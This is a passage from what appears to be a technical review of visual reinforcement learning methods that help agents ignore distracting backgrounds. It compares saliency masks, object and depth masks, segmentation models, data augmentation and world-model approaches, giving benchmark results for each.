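The value module contributes most, but it combines training the critic on altered images with the saliency losses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of focusing, whereas the SGQN ablation does. SVEA, which trains the critic on clean and altered images without saliency, allows a rough estimate. It scores 467 in the same comparison, so the saliency losses would account for up to 266 points if the two methods are otherwise alike.

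Sun and colleagues also measured how well each agent's saliency map matched the task-relevant region, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. SCPL scored 0.566, SGQN 0.463, SVEA 0.462 and SAC 0.341. SGQN and SVEA have almost the same score, but their returns on video hard differ by 280 points, so more accurate maps can't be the whole reason SGQN generalises better.

SGQN also lost its advantage over SVEA in their robot tests. On three simulated tasks with complex pictures on the table, SCPL averaged 65.1, SVEA 46.7 and SGQN 42.0, although SGQN had outscored SVEA in training, 77.4 to 65.7. Bertoin and colleagues had found that SGQN did better than SVEA in similar tasks from the same simulator.

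In CARLA, a driving simulator, agents were trained at noon in clear weather and then tested in rain and at sunset. Sun and colleagues report that SCPL drove 69% further without a collision than SGQN, the next best agent, compared with only 5% further in training. The differences were clearest at sunset. In light rain at sunset, for example, SCPL covered a distance of 243 and SGQN 59. A sunset changes the look of the road as well as its surroundings, and a mask cannot remove the change to the road. The altered training images and the policy module may therefore explain this result better than the saliency losses do.

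### Foreground masks without reward

A mask can also be learned without any information about the task. According to Bertoin and colleagues, VAI, a 2021 method by Wang, Lian and Yu, uses visual attention to extract the foreground, so that the policy's input doesn't vary with the background.

*Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021) trains a foreground mask by reconstruction. It takes two frames from the same game, a source and a target, and trains a decoder to rebuild the target frame from the target's features inside the mask and the source's features outside it. A penalty keeps the mask small. In a shooting game, the decoder can take the unchanging scenery from the source frame, but only the target frame shows where the ships are now, so the mask should cover the ships.

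The agent then multiplies its own features by this mask. In the Atari games Wu and colleagues report, agents with the mask learned faster and scored higher than the same agents without it. They also trained an identical mask network by reward alone, which did better or worse than no mask depending on the game. They used no augmentation, so this is consistent with MaDi's result that reward alone is an unreliable training signal for masks.

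Wu and colleagues also froze masks trained on one game and used them in another. New agents learned Asteroids and Carnival better with masks from Journey Escape or Assault than with no mask. This shows that the mask can find foreground objects in unfamiliar games, but it is not zero-shot generalisation, because the agents trained on the new games. The method is poorly suited to moving backgrounds. A background video changes between the source and target frames, as the ships do, so the decoder needs the mask to cover the video too.

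### World models with masks

World models that learn by reconstruction have a related problem. As in the world model that Tang and colleagues tested, the latent state (the short code for the image) must contain whatever helps to rebuild the image, so a background video can dominate it. DreamerV3, a widely used example, also predicts what will happen next so that an agent can train on imagined experience.

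Two methods from 2026 add a mask to DreamerV3. Both train the mask with inverse dynamics, predicting the agent's action from the change between two consecutive frames. A running robot's legs move in response to its actions, while a video playing behind it does not, so the action can be predicted only if the mask keeps the legs. Neither method uses data augmentation.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) uses a mask that divides a 64 × 64 image into an 8 × 8 grid and gives each square its own weight. It computes these weights from the previous latent state, before the current frame arrives, so a distractor that suddenly appears can't attract the mask in that frame, whereas the cat in front of AttentionAgent could. During training, random noise in the weights exposes the model to many partial views. A small penalty discourages large masks, and the model rebuilds only the part of the image that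 the mask keeps.

Islam and Huber tested six tasks with a new random video frame behind the robot at every step. TaskSense averaged 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. The largest gain was in running with a two-legged robot, where TaskSense scored 531 and DreamerV3 286. Both methods failed to solve two of the tasks. On clean backgrounds TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 777, mainly because TaskSense did worse at running. The mask apparently lowers scores when there is nothing to filter out.

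Removing the inverse-dynamics loss made the attention diffuse and substantially lowered the learning curves in both tasks Islam and Huber examined. Removing the random noise also caused a large drop, so part of the benefit may come from training on varied partial views rather than selecting the right region.

Zhang and colleagues' StarWM separates prediction from image reconstruction more strictly. Its four learned queries each produce a mask over the encoder's feature grid, and the features inside the masks go to the part of the model that makes predictions. A second stream handles the rest of the image and helps with reconstruction, but the model discards this stream when it simulates the future. StarWM also blocks the gradients from reconstruction errors, so these errors can't change the masks.

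Inverse dynamics and a contrastive loss train the masks instead. The contrastive loss makes the selected features similar in neighbouring frames and different from those in a randomly chosen frame. A variant, StarWM-R, also trains the masks to predict reward.

The next table shows Zhang and colleagues' scores averaged over six tasks. "Continuous video" plays a clip in order, and "random frames" shows its frames in random order. R2-Dreamer is a world model that doesn't reconstruct images. Agents trained three times as long with continuous video, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

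| Agent | Clean | Continuous video | Random frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 165 | 247 |
| R2-Dreamer | not reported | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM-R | not reported | 538 | 542 |

The masks greatly improved on DreamerV3 with both types of background. R2-Dreamer did best with continuous video but very poorly with random frames. StarWM and StarWM-R were the only methods that coped with both.

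These scores measure learning with distractors, whereas the video hard scores of SGQN, MaDi and SCPL measure zero-shot generalisation. The StarWM agents trained with video backgrounds, and the TaskSense agents apparently did too. The changing backgrounds give the model examples of what can vary, as blended photographs do for MaDi.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the mask supervision, so that only the prediction model's losses trained the masks. In a separate variant, they kept the supervision but let image reconstruction errors influence the masks as well.

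| Agent | Walking, clean | Walking, random frames | Cheetah running, clean | Cheetah running, random frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarWM | 952 | 873 | 752 | 466 |
| No supervision of the masks | 943 | 135 | 881 | 199 |
| Rebuilding errors also train the masks | 811 | 181 | 642 | 182 |

Without supervision, the agents matched or beat StarWM on clean backgrounds but failed with random frames. Only one of the four masks reliably found the robot, and the others drifted over the background. When reconstruction error also trained the masks, attention spread almost evenly over the image. An attention layer therefore needs the right training signal, without interference from competing signals, even if the agent trains with the distractors present.

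However, inverse dynamics finds what the agent controls, which isn't always what the task requires. In the ball-in-cup task, the ball moves only as a result of the cup's movement. StarWM scored about 100 with either type of video, and StarWM-R, which also uses reward, scored about 300. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target that never moves. With random frames, the contrastive loss kept the target visible because it was one of the few things that stayed the same from frame to frame, and StarWM scored 690. A continuous video also changes little between neighbouring frames, so the contrastive loss favoured the video and the masks failed to keep the target. StarWM scored 391, far below the 881 of DreamerV3, which has no mask. Training the masks to predict reward as well raised the score to 789.

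## Selecting regions with objects, depth and human attention

Masks learned from reward or from the agent's own movements can miss something necessary for the task, as StarWM's masks missed the target in Reacher. Outside knowledge could supply what they miss. For example, if another system can already find cubes, an agent that has to lift one need not discover by trial and error that cubes matter.

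This knowledge comes mainly from four sources. Object detectors draw boxes around things and often name them. Segmentation models trace outlines. Depth cameras measure the distance to each point in a scene, which stays the same when the scene's colours change. People can also mark what they think is important. An agent can use any of this as a mask that removes the rest of the image, as an extra channel alongside the full image, or as a list of objects that replaces the image.

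### Four kinds of object mask

*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds one channel per detected object to the three colour channels, so the agent still receives the whole screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) instead removes everything outside the objects' bounding boxes. Its method, OCCAM, has four versions. The table shows the result of each on a strip of four pixels from Freeway, containing road, a car, more road and the chicken.

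| Input | What it keeps | Strip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | Everything | 90, 200, 90, 150 |
| Object mask | The pixels inside each box | 0, 200, 0, 150 |
| Binary mask | Where the boxes are | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Class mask | Where they are, with one shade per type of object | 0, 0.5, 0, 1 |
| Planes | A separate binary image for each type | Cars: 0, 1, 0, 0; chickens: 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on 12 Atari games with each kind of input, using three runs per game. On the original games, the masked agents generally scored about as well as the pixel agents or better. The agents then played altered versions without further training. These are the scores before and after four changes of colour:

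| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, recoloured boxers | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 |
| Freeway, black cars | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 |
| Riverraid, second set of colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 |

Object masks helped a lot in Riverraid but not at all in Freeway, where the colour change affects the objects themselves. Binary masks remained effective in all four games, but this is almost true by definition, because changing the colours doesn't change the agent's input as long as the boxes stay in the same places.

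The result therefore depends on the detector. Blüml and colleagues took their boxes from OCAtari, a tool built to extract objects from these games. A detector that has seen only coloured cars may do worse at finding a black one. Naming the objects can also introduce errors. When the enemy warriors in Amidar became pigs, the score of agents with binary masks rose from 520 to 531, but that of agents with planes fell from 526 to 108, perhaps because the pigs ended up in a different plane.

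### Pong without the shortcut

Pong agents can learn to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the "Lazy Enemy" version, the opponent freezes each time it returns the ball, which exposes this shortcut. The "Hidden Enemy" version removes the opponent from view. Blüml and colleagues also tested a "semantic vector", which lists properties such as the objects' positions as numbers and contains no image.

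| Input | Original | Lazy Enemy | Hidden Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| Semantic vector | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All six agents played perfectly in training, but they had learned different things. The agent with the semantic vector lost every point once the opponent stopped moving. It had always received the ball's exact position, so a clean description of the scene was not enough to stop it from relying on the opponent's movement.

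The reason object masks prevented it is less clear, because the masks leave the opponent's paddle visible. Blüml and colleagues credit the combination of masking with the convolutional network's preference for local patterns. Since the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, a network that attends to what is nearby should learn to use the ball. But the pixel agent also has a convolutional network, and Pong's background is nearly uniform, so the mask removes little distracting detail. Masking may also help by making the small ball stand out more against black, but the experiment doesn't test this.

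The ranking of the masks is not very stable either. The scores above come from a deterministic version of the game. When the game randomly repeated a quarter of the actions, planes scored 16.9 against the lazy opponent, object masks 12.1, class masks 2.6 and pixels −7.1. Pixel agents also differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, scored 18 against the lazy opponent in the deterministic version but only 1.3 with random repeats.

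*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, suggests that the problem with the semantic vector is its absolute coordinates. It describes each object by its position relative to an "anchor", usually the player. If the ball is at (60, 80) and the agent's paddle is at (140, 95), the ball's relative position is (−80, −15). Moving the whole picture five pixels to the right changes both absolute positions but not the relative one.

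Two agents that used absolute coordinates fell from 18 to −20 and −19 when the opponent was hidden. The same two networks with relative coordinates scored 14 and 18, about the same as with the opponent visible. The opponent's relative height still tracks the ball's during training, so the shortcut remains available, and it is unclear why these agents didn't use it. The pixel agent in this study scored 17 with or without the opponent, which is further evidence that learning from pixels need not make an agent depend completely on the opponent's paddle.

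Relative coordinates also help agents cope when the picture shifts within the frame, a problem that masks don't solve. When Derstroff and colleagues tested such a shift, pixel agents lost 88% of their performance, while a transformer (a network built from attention layers) with relative coordinates lost about 1%. But across ten altered Atari games, with one change per game, that transformer lost 4% and the pixel agents only 7%, so the advantage of describing objects depends heavily on which change is tested.

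### A river outside the mask

Masks protect agents much less when the rules or the layout change. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stop at the edge of the screen, so the chicken can walk straight across. Blüml and colleagues found that PPO agents with pixels and with all four masks scored between 0 and 8 in this version, down from about 32 or 33. They had apparently learned to cross in time with the traffic. A version of Frostbite with stationary ice is less informative, because these agents had barely learned the original game.

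Riverraid shows a different kind of failure, in which the mask removes something that the agent needs. The player flies a jet along a winding river and shoots at targets. OCCAM keeps the jet and the targets but removes the river, and the masked agents still score about 8,000 in the original game. In "Linear River", the river is straight and has the same width throughout:

| Agent | Original river | Linear River |
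|---|---|---|
| PPO, pixels | 7,849 | 6,689 |
| PPO, object masks | 7,939 | 2,904 |
| PPO, binary masks | 8,077 | 2,705 |
| PPO, class masks | 8,160 | 2,833 |
| PPO, planes | 7,954 | 2,932 |
| DQN, pixels | 8,987 | 13,066 |

Blüml and colleagues say that agents can learn the river's layout by playing, and that a new layout can then drastically lower their scores. In effect, they attribute the lower scores to the river's absence from the masks, although they did not test this by adding the banks back. The explanation is plausible. An agent that can't see the banks can still learn when to turn, for instance by using the targets as landmarks, but those turns are wrong on a straight river. The DQN agent's higher score suggests that the straight river is easier for an agent that can see it.

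However, seeing the layout does not guarantee success. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masked agents never see the maze walls, yet they scored between 4,549 and 7,188 in training, compared with 3,174 for the pixel agent. On the second maze, the masked agents' scores fell to between 264 and 435, and the pixel agent's fell to 168 even though it could see the new walls.

### General segmentation models

OCAtari works only for Atari games. For other images, researchers can use Segment Anything (SAM), a general model that outlines the object indicated by a point or a box. *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model* (2023) introduced SAM-G, which finds the task-relevant objects in each frame and gives the agent an image of only those objects. In tests on 11 tasks from two domains, it improved on the best earlier method in the video hard setting by 44% in one domain and 29% in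 the other. SAM-G was slow because it ran the segmentation model at every step.

Brown and Berseth (2025) point out in *SegDAC* that SAM-G needs a reference image with a correct mask and looks for matching points in new frames, so it does not work out for itself which objects are relevant. Their agent, SegDAC, needs only a few words per task, such as "robot", "cube" and "background". The YOLO-World detector finds boxes that match the words, and a fast version of SAM traces the outlines. SegDAC then averages the segmentation encoder's features within each outline to produce one vector, or token, per segment.

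The actor and critic each use attention to combine these tokens, along with each segment's position. The number of segments can change from 5 to 21 within an episode. The detector and segmentation model stay frozen, and the standard SAC loss trains the rest of the agent without data augmentation. Because "background" is one of the words, the agent also receives background tokens and has to learn to ignore them. Brown and Berseth found that including these tokens improved generalisation. SegDAC uses outside knowledge to divide up the image, but it learns from reward how much weight to give each part.

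Brown and Berseth trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and tested them under 12 kinds of visual change, including new textures, lighting and camera positions. At the hardest level, SegDAC's return was 88% higher than that of SAM-G, the next best method. MaDi, which learns its mask from reward, lost 59% of its training performance.

Part of SegDAC's lead comes from learning the tasks better during training. When the table had a confusing colour, such as the cube's, SegDAC had the highest return on six of the eight tasks, but SAM-G kept a larger share of its training return on six. On the cube-picking task, SegDAC's return fell 68% to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, while SAM-G's fell 11% to 0.09. These figures imply training returns of about 0.34 and 0.10, respectively.

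Replacing the separate tokens with one averaged vector lowered performance on seven of the eight tasks, so the frozen encoder alone does not explain how well SegDAC learns. This comparison also replaced the attention network with a simpler one and measured learning in the unaltered scenes. It is still unclear how much of the robustness to new scenes comes from dividing the image into objects and how much comes from the pretrained features.

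### Masking the loss instead of the image

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) uses segmentation for agents that learn from videos without recorded actions. One network summarises the change between two frames in a short code, called a latent action. Another network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and this code. A background video can dominate the code, as in world models that learn by reconstruction.

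MaskLAM counts prediction errors only on the robot's pixels. Suppose the prediction is off by 2 on a robot pixel and by 10 on a background pixel. The ordinary squared error is 4 + 100 = 104, so the model can reduce it most by describing the background better. With the mask, the error is 4, and a better description of the background can't reduce it. The networks still receive the full image, with the mask as an extra channel, so they can use objects outside the mask.

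A policy then learns to imitate the latent actions, and a decoder learns from a small set of labelled examples to turn them into real actions. The method does not learn from reward. On four tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, the resulting policies reached 36% of the expert's return with masks from SAM 2.1, compared with 8% for the same approach without masks. Perfect masks from the simulator gave 38%, so segmentation errors made little difference. A method that used real action labels during pre-training reached 57%.

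Fechner and colleagues also deliberately shrank or expanded the masks by up to three pixels, which reduced the overlap with the correct mask (the shared area divided by the combined area) to as little as 0.4. The latent actions still predicted the real actions better than those of the three methods without action labels. In another test, hiding up to 75% of the robot during training barely increased the error with the masked loss, but more than doubled the error without it.

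These tests cover masks with inaccurate edges or missing parts, but not cases where SAM masks the wrong object because it misinterprets a prompt or loses track of its target. The agents also trained with distractors present, so the results are not zero-shot. Masking the input worked as well as masking the loss, but Fechner and colleagues expect input masking to do worse in real videos, where a mask of the robot alone would hide the cup it is reaching for.

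### Masks computed from depth

The mask network in MaDi computes its mask from the colour image, so an unfamiliar image can lead to a bad mask. Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *DeGuV*, avoid this by computing the mask from depth:

masked image = colour image ⊙ M(depth image)

M is a small mask network that, like MaDi's, learns from the critic's loss. If a test changes only colours, textures and brightness, the depth image stays the same, and so does the mask for any given arrangement of objects. The colours inside the mask can still change, so DeGuV also trains on altered images and uses a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to give an image and its altered copy similar features.

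Pham and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks and tested it at three levels of visual change. Returns for two of the tasks were:

| Task | Agent | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | MaDi | 365 | 130 | 11 | 23 |
| Lifting a cube | DeGuV | 444 | 294 | 325 | 227 |
| Two arms, peg in hole | MaDi | 356 | 356 | 280 | 225 |
| Two arms, peg in hole | DeGuV | 381 | 376 | 378 | 372 |

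Across all four tasks, DeGuV kept 82.5% of its training return, while the five other methods kept between 41% and 56%. In an example from the lifting task, DeGuV's mask revealed 16% of the image at both the easy and hard levels, while MaDi's revealed 76% at the easy level and 54% at the hard level.

These large differences fit the idea that a selector needs an input that doesn't change. But Pham and colleagues did not compare DeGuV with a version that has the same losses and computes its mask from colour, so the contribution of depth is uncertain. The tests also suit the method because none of the changes affects depth, as a new object on the table would. Pham and colleagues ran the lifting policy on a real robot without further training, and the mask still selected the gripper and the cube, but they report no success rate. They had to filter the depth images first because real depth cameras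 are noisy.

### Clicks from people

*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) asks a person to click on the parts of an image that matter for the task. Each click marks a spot on a 256 × 256 image that fades from a weight of 1 at its centre to about 0.61 at a distance of 10 pixels and 0.14 at 20. A network learns from a few of these annotated images to predict a saliency map for any image. These maps show what a person considers important, whereas SGQN's saliency maps show what affects the agent's output.

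Liang and colleagues compared several ways of giving the map to a convolutional encoder. The success rates are averages over four simulated robot tasks:

| Input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Image only | 46% |
| Saliency map only | 5% |
| Image multiplied by the map | 36% |
| Image with the map as an extra channel | 58% |

Adding the map as an extra channel helped, but using it as a mask hurt performance. Liang and colleagues suggest that masking can make different situations look too similar. Manchin and colleagues' attention layers also worked better when added to the ordinary features than when used to filter them.

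The full version of ViSaRL uses a transformer encoder, which is first trained to reconstruct images and saliency maps with three quarters of their patches missing. The encoder then stays frozen while SAC trains the policy. This raised the average success rate from 48% with images alone to 65%. Using depth maps instead of saliency maps brought no improvement. This is compatible with the DeGuV results, because Liang and colleagues used depth as an additional input and measured how well agents learned a task, not how well they performed with new colours.

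ViSaRL averaged 748 on four tasks from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark with video backgrounds, compared with 534 for random cropping. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, because ViSaRL also had a pretrained transformer. The saliency predictor also has to work on the new images, and an unfamiliar background could cause errors in its predictions.

### Deciding what counts

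All these methods move some of the work from the agent to a person, who can get it wrong. If the person treats the river as background, the masked agents depend on one course. Binary masks cause a similar problem in Ms. Pac-Man because they discard the ghosts' colour, which shows whether they are dangerous. Planes require a list of object types, SAM-G a reference mask and ViSaRL clicks for each task. The words that SegDAC needs take less work to provide, since replacing them with synonyms, or using one list for all tasks, made no measurable difference. DeGuV requires the least human input, but it also gives the agent no information about relevance beyond the reward.

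Derstroff and colleagues measured how much one such choice can matter. In their game Tag, the agent has to catch a moving target among distractors that move in the same way. They trained the same transformer with different anchors and counted its catches in 500 steps:

| Positions relative to | Catches |
|---|---|
| The player | 22.4 |
| The target | 20.7 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| A distractor | 0.7 |
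| Nothing (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 |

All the anchored agents received a description of the same objects, but the description was useful only with a sensible anchor. The agent that used the player as its anchor trained with five distractors and did just as well with ten, catching the target 22.5 times. Selective attention should provide this kind of robustness. However, the target and the distractors differ only in a label supplied with each object, and in Tag this label is always correct.

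## The case for varied training images and better encoders

If an encoder computes the same features whatever is behind the robot, the policy can ignore the background without a selector. According to the view that rivals selective attention, an encoder can learn to do this from images that vary enough, and a selector only adds another component that can fail on an unfamiliar image. The cart example supports part of this view, because masking and varied data led to the same policy.

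Varied images can also prepare an agent for changes that a mask can't remove, such as a new colour on the robot's body. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for both approaches on five tasks from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. With strongly randomised colours, SVEA, which uses data augmentation without masks, averaged 889, while the saliency-guided SGQN averaged 845. SGQN's large lead over SVEA on video hard, where only the background changes, doesn't extend to these colour changes.

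### Random overlay, SODA and SVEA

Blending photographs into the training images can destabilise learning, because a critic learns from its own estimates. Its target for an observation is the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next observation. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the critic values the next observation at 80. The target is then 80.2. If blending different photographs into the next observation makes that value vary between 60 and 100, the target for the same event varies between 60.4 and 100.

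SODA, the method that Hansen and Wang introduced together with random overlay, trains the policy and critic on clean images only. It uses altered images in a separate step after every second reinforcement learning update. In that step, the encoder and two small networks turn an altered observation into 100 numbers, and a slowly changing copy of the encoder, with its own small network, turns the clean original into 100 target numbers. SODA scales both lists to length 1 and penalises the squared distance between them. With only two numbers, a prediction of (0.8, 0.6) for a target of (1, 0) would give a penalty of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4.

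The loss falls as the photograph has less effect on the features. Giving every image the same features would also lower the loss, but reinforcement learning trains the same encoder and pushes it away from that solution.

SVEA (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) does train the critic on altered images, but it computes the targets from clean ones. In the example, the target stays at 80.2, and the critic learns to output 80.2 for both the clean and the altered version of the current observation.

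By 2026, SODA and SVEA serve mainly as baselines. Newer methods mix several kinds of alteration, apply them inside the encoder, or extend SODA's matching of features to predictions about the future. One reason for mixing is that the choice of alteration matters a lot. Wang and colleagues compared random overlay with random convolution, which passes the image through a layer with random weights and so changes colours and textures but mostly preserves shapes. These are averages over five tasks:

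| Method | Alteration in training | Strong colour changes | Video easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Random convolution | 848 | 583 |
| SODA | Random overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA | Random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA | Random overlay | 889 | 848 |

They conclude that each alteration prepares an agent mainly for its own kind of change. This is clearly true of convolution, which left both methods much weaker against videos. With overlay, both methods lost very little performance on colours, perhaps because a blended photograph changes colours too.

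### Variation inside the encoder

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, altered the features instead of the image. Their first layer, CrossNorm, gives each channel of a feature map the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in another observation. For example, a channel containing (3, 3, 5, 5) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If the other observation's channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the values become (8, 8, 12, 12). The pattern stays the same, but the overall level and contrast change. Images from a single environment have very similar statistics, so the layer takes the statistics from a random crop of the other observation to make them more varied.

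CrossNorm is active only during training. A second layer, SelfNorm, remains active afterwards and rescales each channel's mean and standard deviation by learned factors. Li and colleagues compute these factors with what they call attention functions, but these functions don't select regions of the image.

They added both layers to DrQ-v2, an actor-critic method that learns from slightly shifted images, and trained it to drive in the CARLA simulator in one kind of weather. The table gives the return in that weather and the average return across six others.

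| Agent | Trained at a wet, cloudy sunset | Trained in hard rain at noon |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 249 → 76 | 249 → 18 |
| DrQ-v2 + both layers | 225 → 230 | 225 → 206 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 221 → 153 | 243 → 81 |
| SVEA, random overlay | 173 → 109 | 204 → 61 |

With the layers, the agent kept about 97% of its training return, compared with about 19% without them. (The paper's abstract gives 14%, which doesn't match its table.) Li and colleagues attribute SVEA's losses to alterations that don't resemble weather.

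The layers helped much less against videos. On four tasks from video hard, they raised the average score of DrQ, the predecessor of DrQ-v2, from 156 to 257 and that of SVEA from 502 to 615. They made almost no difference to PIE-G, an agent with an encoder pretrained on photographs (640 and 639). Dusk and rain change brightness and contrast across much of the picture, which is close to what CrossNorm trains the agent on, whereas a video adds new shapes.

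Normalisation itself may explain little of the improvement. SelfNorm alone lowered the walking score on video easy from 682 to 207, and the more common batch normalisation halved the walking score under strong colour changes. CrossNorm alone did about as well as the two together on the DMControl tasks, but in CARLA it averaged 183, compared with 230 for the two together. Li and colleagues describe CrossNorm as a form of data augmentation, so most of the improvement probably also comes from varied training.

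### Sharper images and larger encoders

Procgen normally renders its games at 64 × 64 pixels, which can make it hard to tell, for example, which way the player's fish is facing. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rendered all 16 games at five resolutions, from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112, with the same field of view. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels per game and tested them on new levels.

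The encoder's final layers determined whether the extra detail helped. The usual IMPALA encoder shrinks the image by a factor of 8 along each side, so a 64 × 64 image becomes an 8 × 8 grid and a 112 × 112 image becomes a 14 × 14 grid. It then feeds every number in the grid to a layer with 256 outputs. With 64 channels, that layer has about 1.05 million weights at the lower resolution and 3.2 million at the higher one. A variant called Impoola first averages each channel over the whole grid, so the same layer has 16,384 weights at any resolution.

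On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal, Impoola's best test score was 0.674, at 112 pixels. IMPALA's best was 0.527, at 80 pixels, and higher resolutions made it worse. Impoola's best was 28% higher than IMPALA's, but this overstates the effect of resolution because the architectures also differ. Impoola's best score was about 18% higher than its score at 64 pixels, and this gain includes the effect of doubling the number of channels.

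Higher-resolution images improved generalisation as well as performance. In the widest Impoola network, the gap between training and test scores fell from about 0.3 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and Starpilot, and small in CoinRun and Jumper. Both encoders benefited from higher resolution in a harder version of the benchmark. Training at 112 pixels took about 2.7 times as long as at 64.

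Averaging over the whole grid is the same as soft attention with equal weights everywhere, so it selects nothing. In Starpilot, Trumpp and colleagues used gradient saliency maps to count the pixels with a large effect on the policy's output. The share of such pixels still fell for Impoola, from about 28% of the image at 64 pixels to 18% at 112, but hardly changed for IMPALA. This is a single game, but it suggests that an encoder that represents small objects clearly may learn to focus on them without a selector.

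Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, changed the encoder in VSOP, an algorithm designed to explore more. They gave the encoder 16 frames instead of one, used convolutions that slide across time as well as space, and doubled the number of channels. The average test score rose from 0.42 to 0.64. When they gave PPO eight frames and the new convolutions, it didn't improve in the same way and got worse in some games. They suspect that PPO collects too little new information for a better encoder to use. If so, better encoders depend on varied data.

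Both Procgen studies test new levels of familiar games. Neither replaces the background behind an otherwise unchanged scene.

### Consistent predictions in VIGOR

New backgrounds cause an additional problem for an agent that plans with a world model, because an error in the encoder's output enters the model's first prediction and carries into each later one. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, October 2026) trains the predictions themselves to be insensitive to altered images. It builds on TD-MPC2, a world model that plans a few steps ahead without reconstructing images.

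VIGOR shifts every training image by a few pixels and blends half of the images with photographs. From each image, the model predicts its own latent states for the next three steps. The loss compares each prediction with the encoder's output for the actual frame at that step, without a photograph. It therefore trains predictions from cluttered images to match those from clean ones. A second loss, adapted from SODA, matches the encoder's outputs for the two versions of each frame.

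Park and colleagues trained agents in clean scenes on six DMControl tasks and four robot-arm tasks from the Robosuite simulator, with ten runs each. They then tested the agents under seven kinds of change: to the colour of the robot or background, the background video, the camera position, and the position, colour and movement of the light. SRM, the next best method, augments the training images by removing random frequencies.

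| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 | SVEA | SRM | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 599 | 726 | 752 | 778 |
| Robosuite | 40 | 83 | 92 | 132 |

VIGOR's large gain over TD-MPC2 shows that the method works, although its lead over SRM on DMControl is only 3.4%. VIGOR also raised DreamerV3's DMControl score from 635 to 768.

VIGOR apparently needs both its two consistency losses and some strong image alteration, though several kinds of alteration work. Park and colleagues conclude that consistency drives the robustness, not the choice of augmentation, and agents stayed robust on three tasks when random convolution or SRM's alterations replaced the photographs. But on a smaller set of tasks, agents trained with small shifts as the only alteration reached 83% of VIGOR's score on DMControl and 47% on Robosuite. Without the two consistency losses, they reached 76% and 33%.

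VIGOR does not mask image regions, and the comparison includes no agent that selects them. SGQN appears only in the survey of related work. The most similar agent compared is HRSSM, a world model that hides parts of its training frames, which is closer to augmentation than to selection. It averaged 663 on DMControl and 45 on Robosuite. VIGOR was at or near the top on every kind of change except video backgrounds, where selective attention should help most. SimGRL, an augmentation method that trains with shifted photographs, did best on the hard videos.

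### Variational bisimulation

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, by Freed, Singh and colleagues (November 2026), uses reward to define what an encoder may ignore. A bisimulation puts two situations in the same group if each action earns the same rewards in both and has the same chance of leading to each group. Two images of a robot arm belong in the same group if the arm and the target are in the same positions, even if the background videos differ. Moving the target changes the rewards, so the situation then belongs in a different group.

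The VIBES method compresses everything the agent has seen into a latent state of 50 numbers with a little random noise. One network predicts the reward from this state. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and a third, the adversary, makes the same prediction with access to all the earlier images. If the adversary predicts better, the encoder has dropped something useful, and the loss trains the encoder to keep it.

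This objective doesn't penalise an encoder for also keeping the background. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to discard it comes from the limited capacity of the noisy state, which their theorems don't cover.

VIBES averaged 701 on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite with moving video backgrounds, changing colours and a moving camera, while HRSSM averaged 599 and DreamerV3 277. The most striking result was in Reacher, where VIBES scored 930 and HRSSM 598. StarWM's masks worked poorly in this task because the target never moves, but VIBES has to keep the target to predict the reward. A version of VIBES without the adversary scored 925, so predicting reward seems to be enough in this case.

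VIBES uses no masks or data augmentation, but it still trains on varied images. As with StarWM, the distractors were present during training. VIBES was trained with four videos and tested with four others, so the result shows transfer to new videos rather than from clean scenes to cluttered ones.

In a second experiment, a robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of photographed rooms, and training and testing used the same 88 rooms. DreamerV3 scored 607 on the cube and 851 on the tap, and VIBES scored 562 and 757, with no statistically clear difference. But when Freed and colleagues looked up the most similar latent states for a given image, 41% of DreamerV3's matches showed the same room, compared with 6% to 8% for VIBES. A model can evidently group images by background and still perform well when tested on backgrounds it was trained on.

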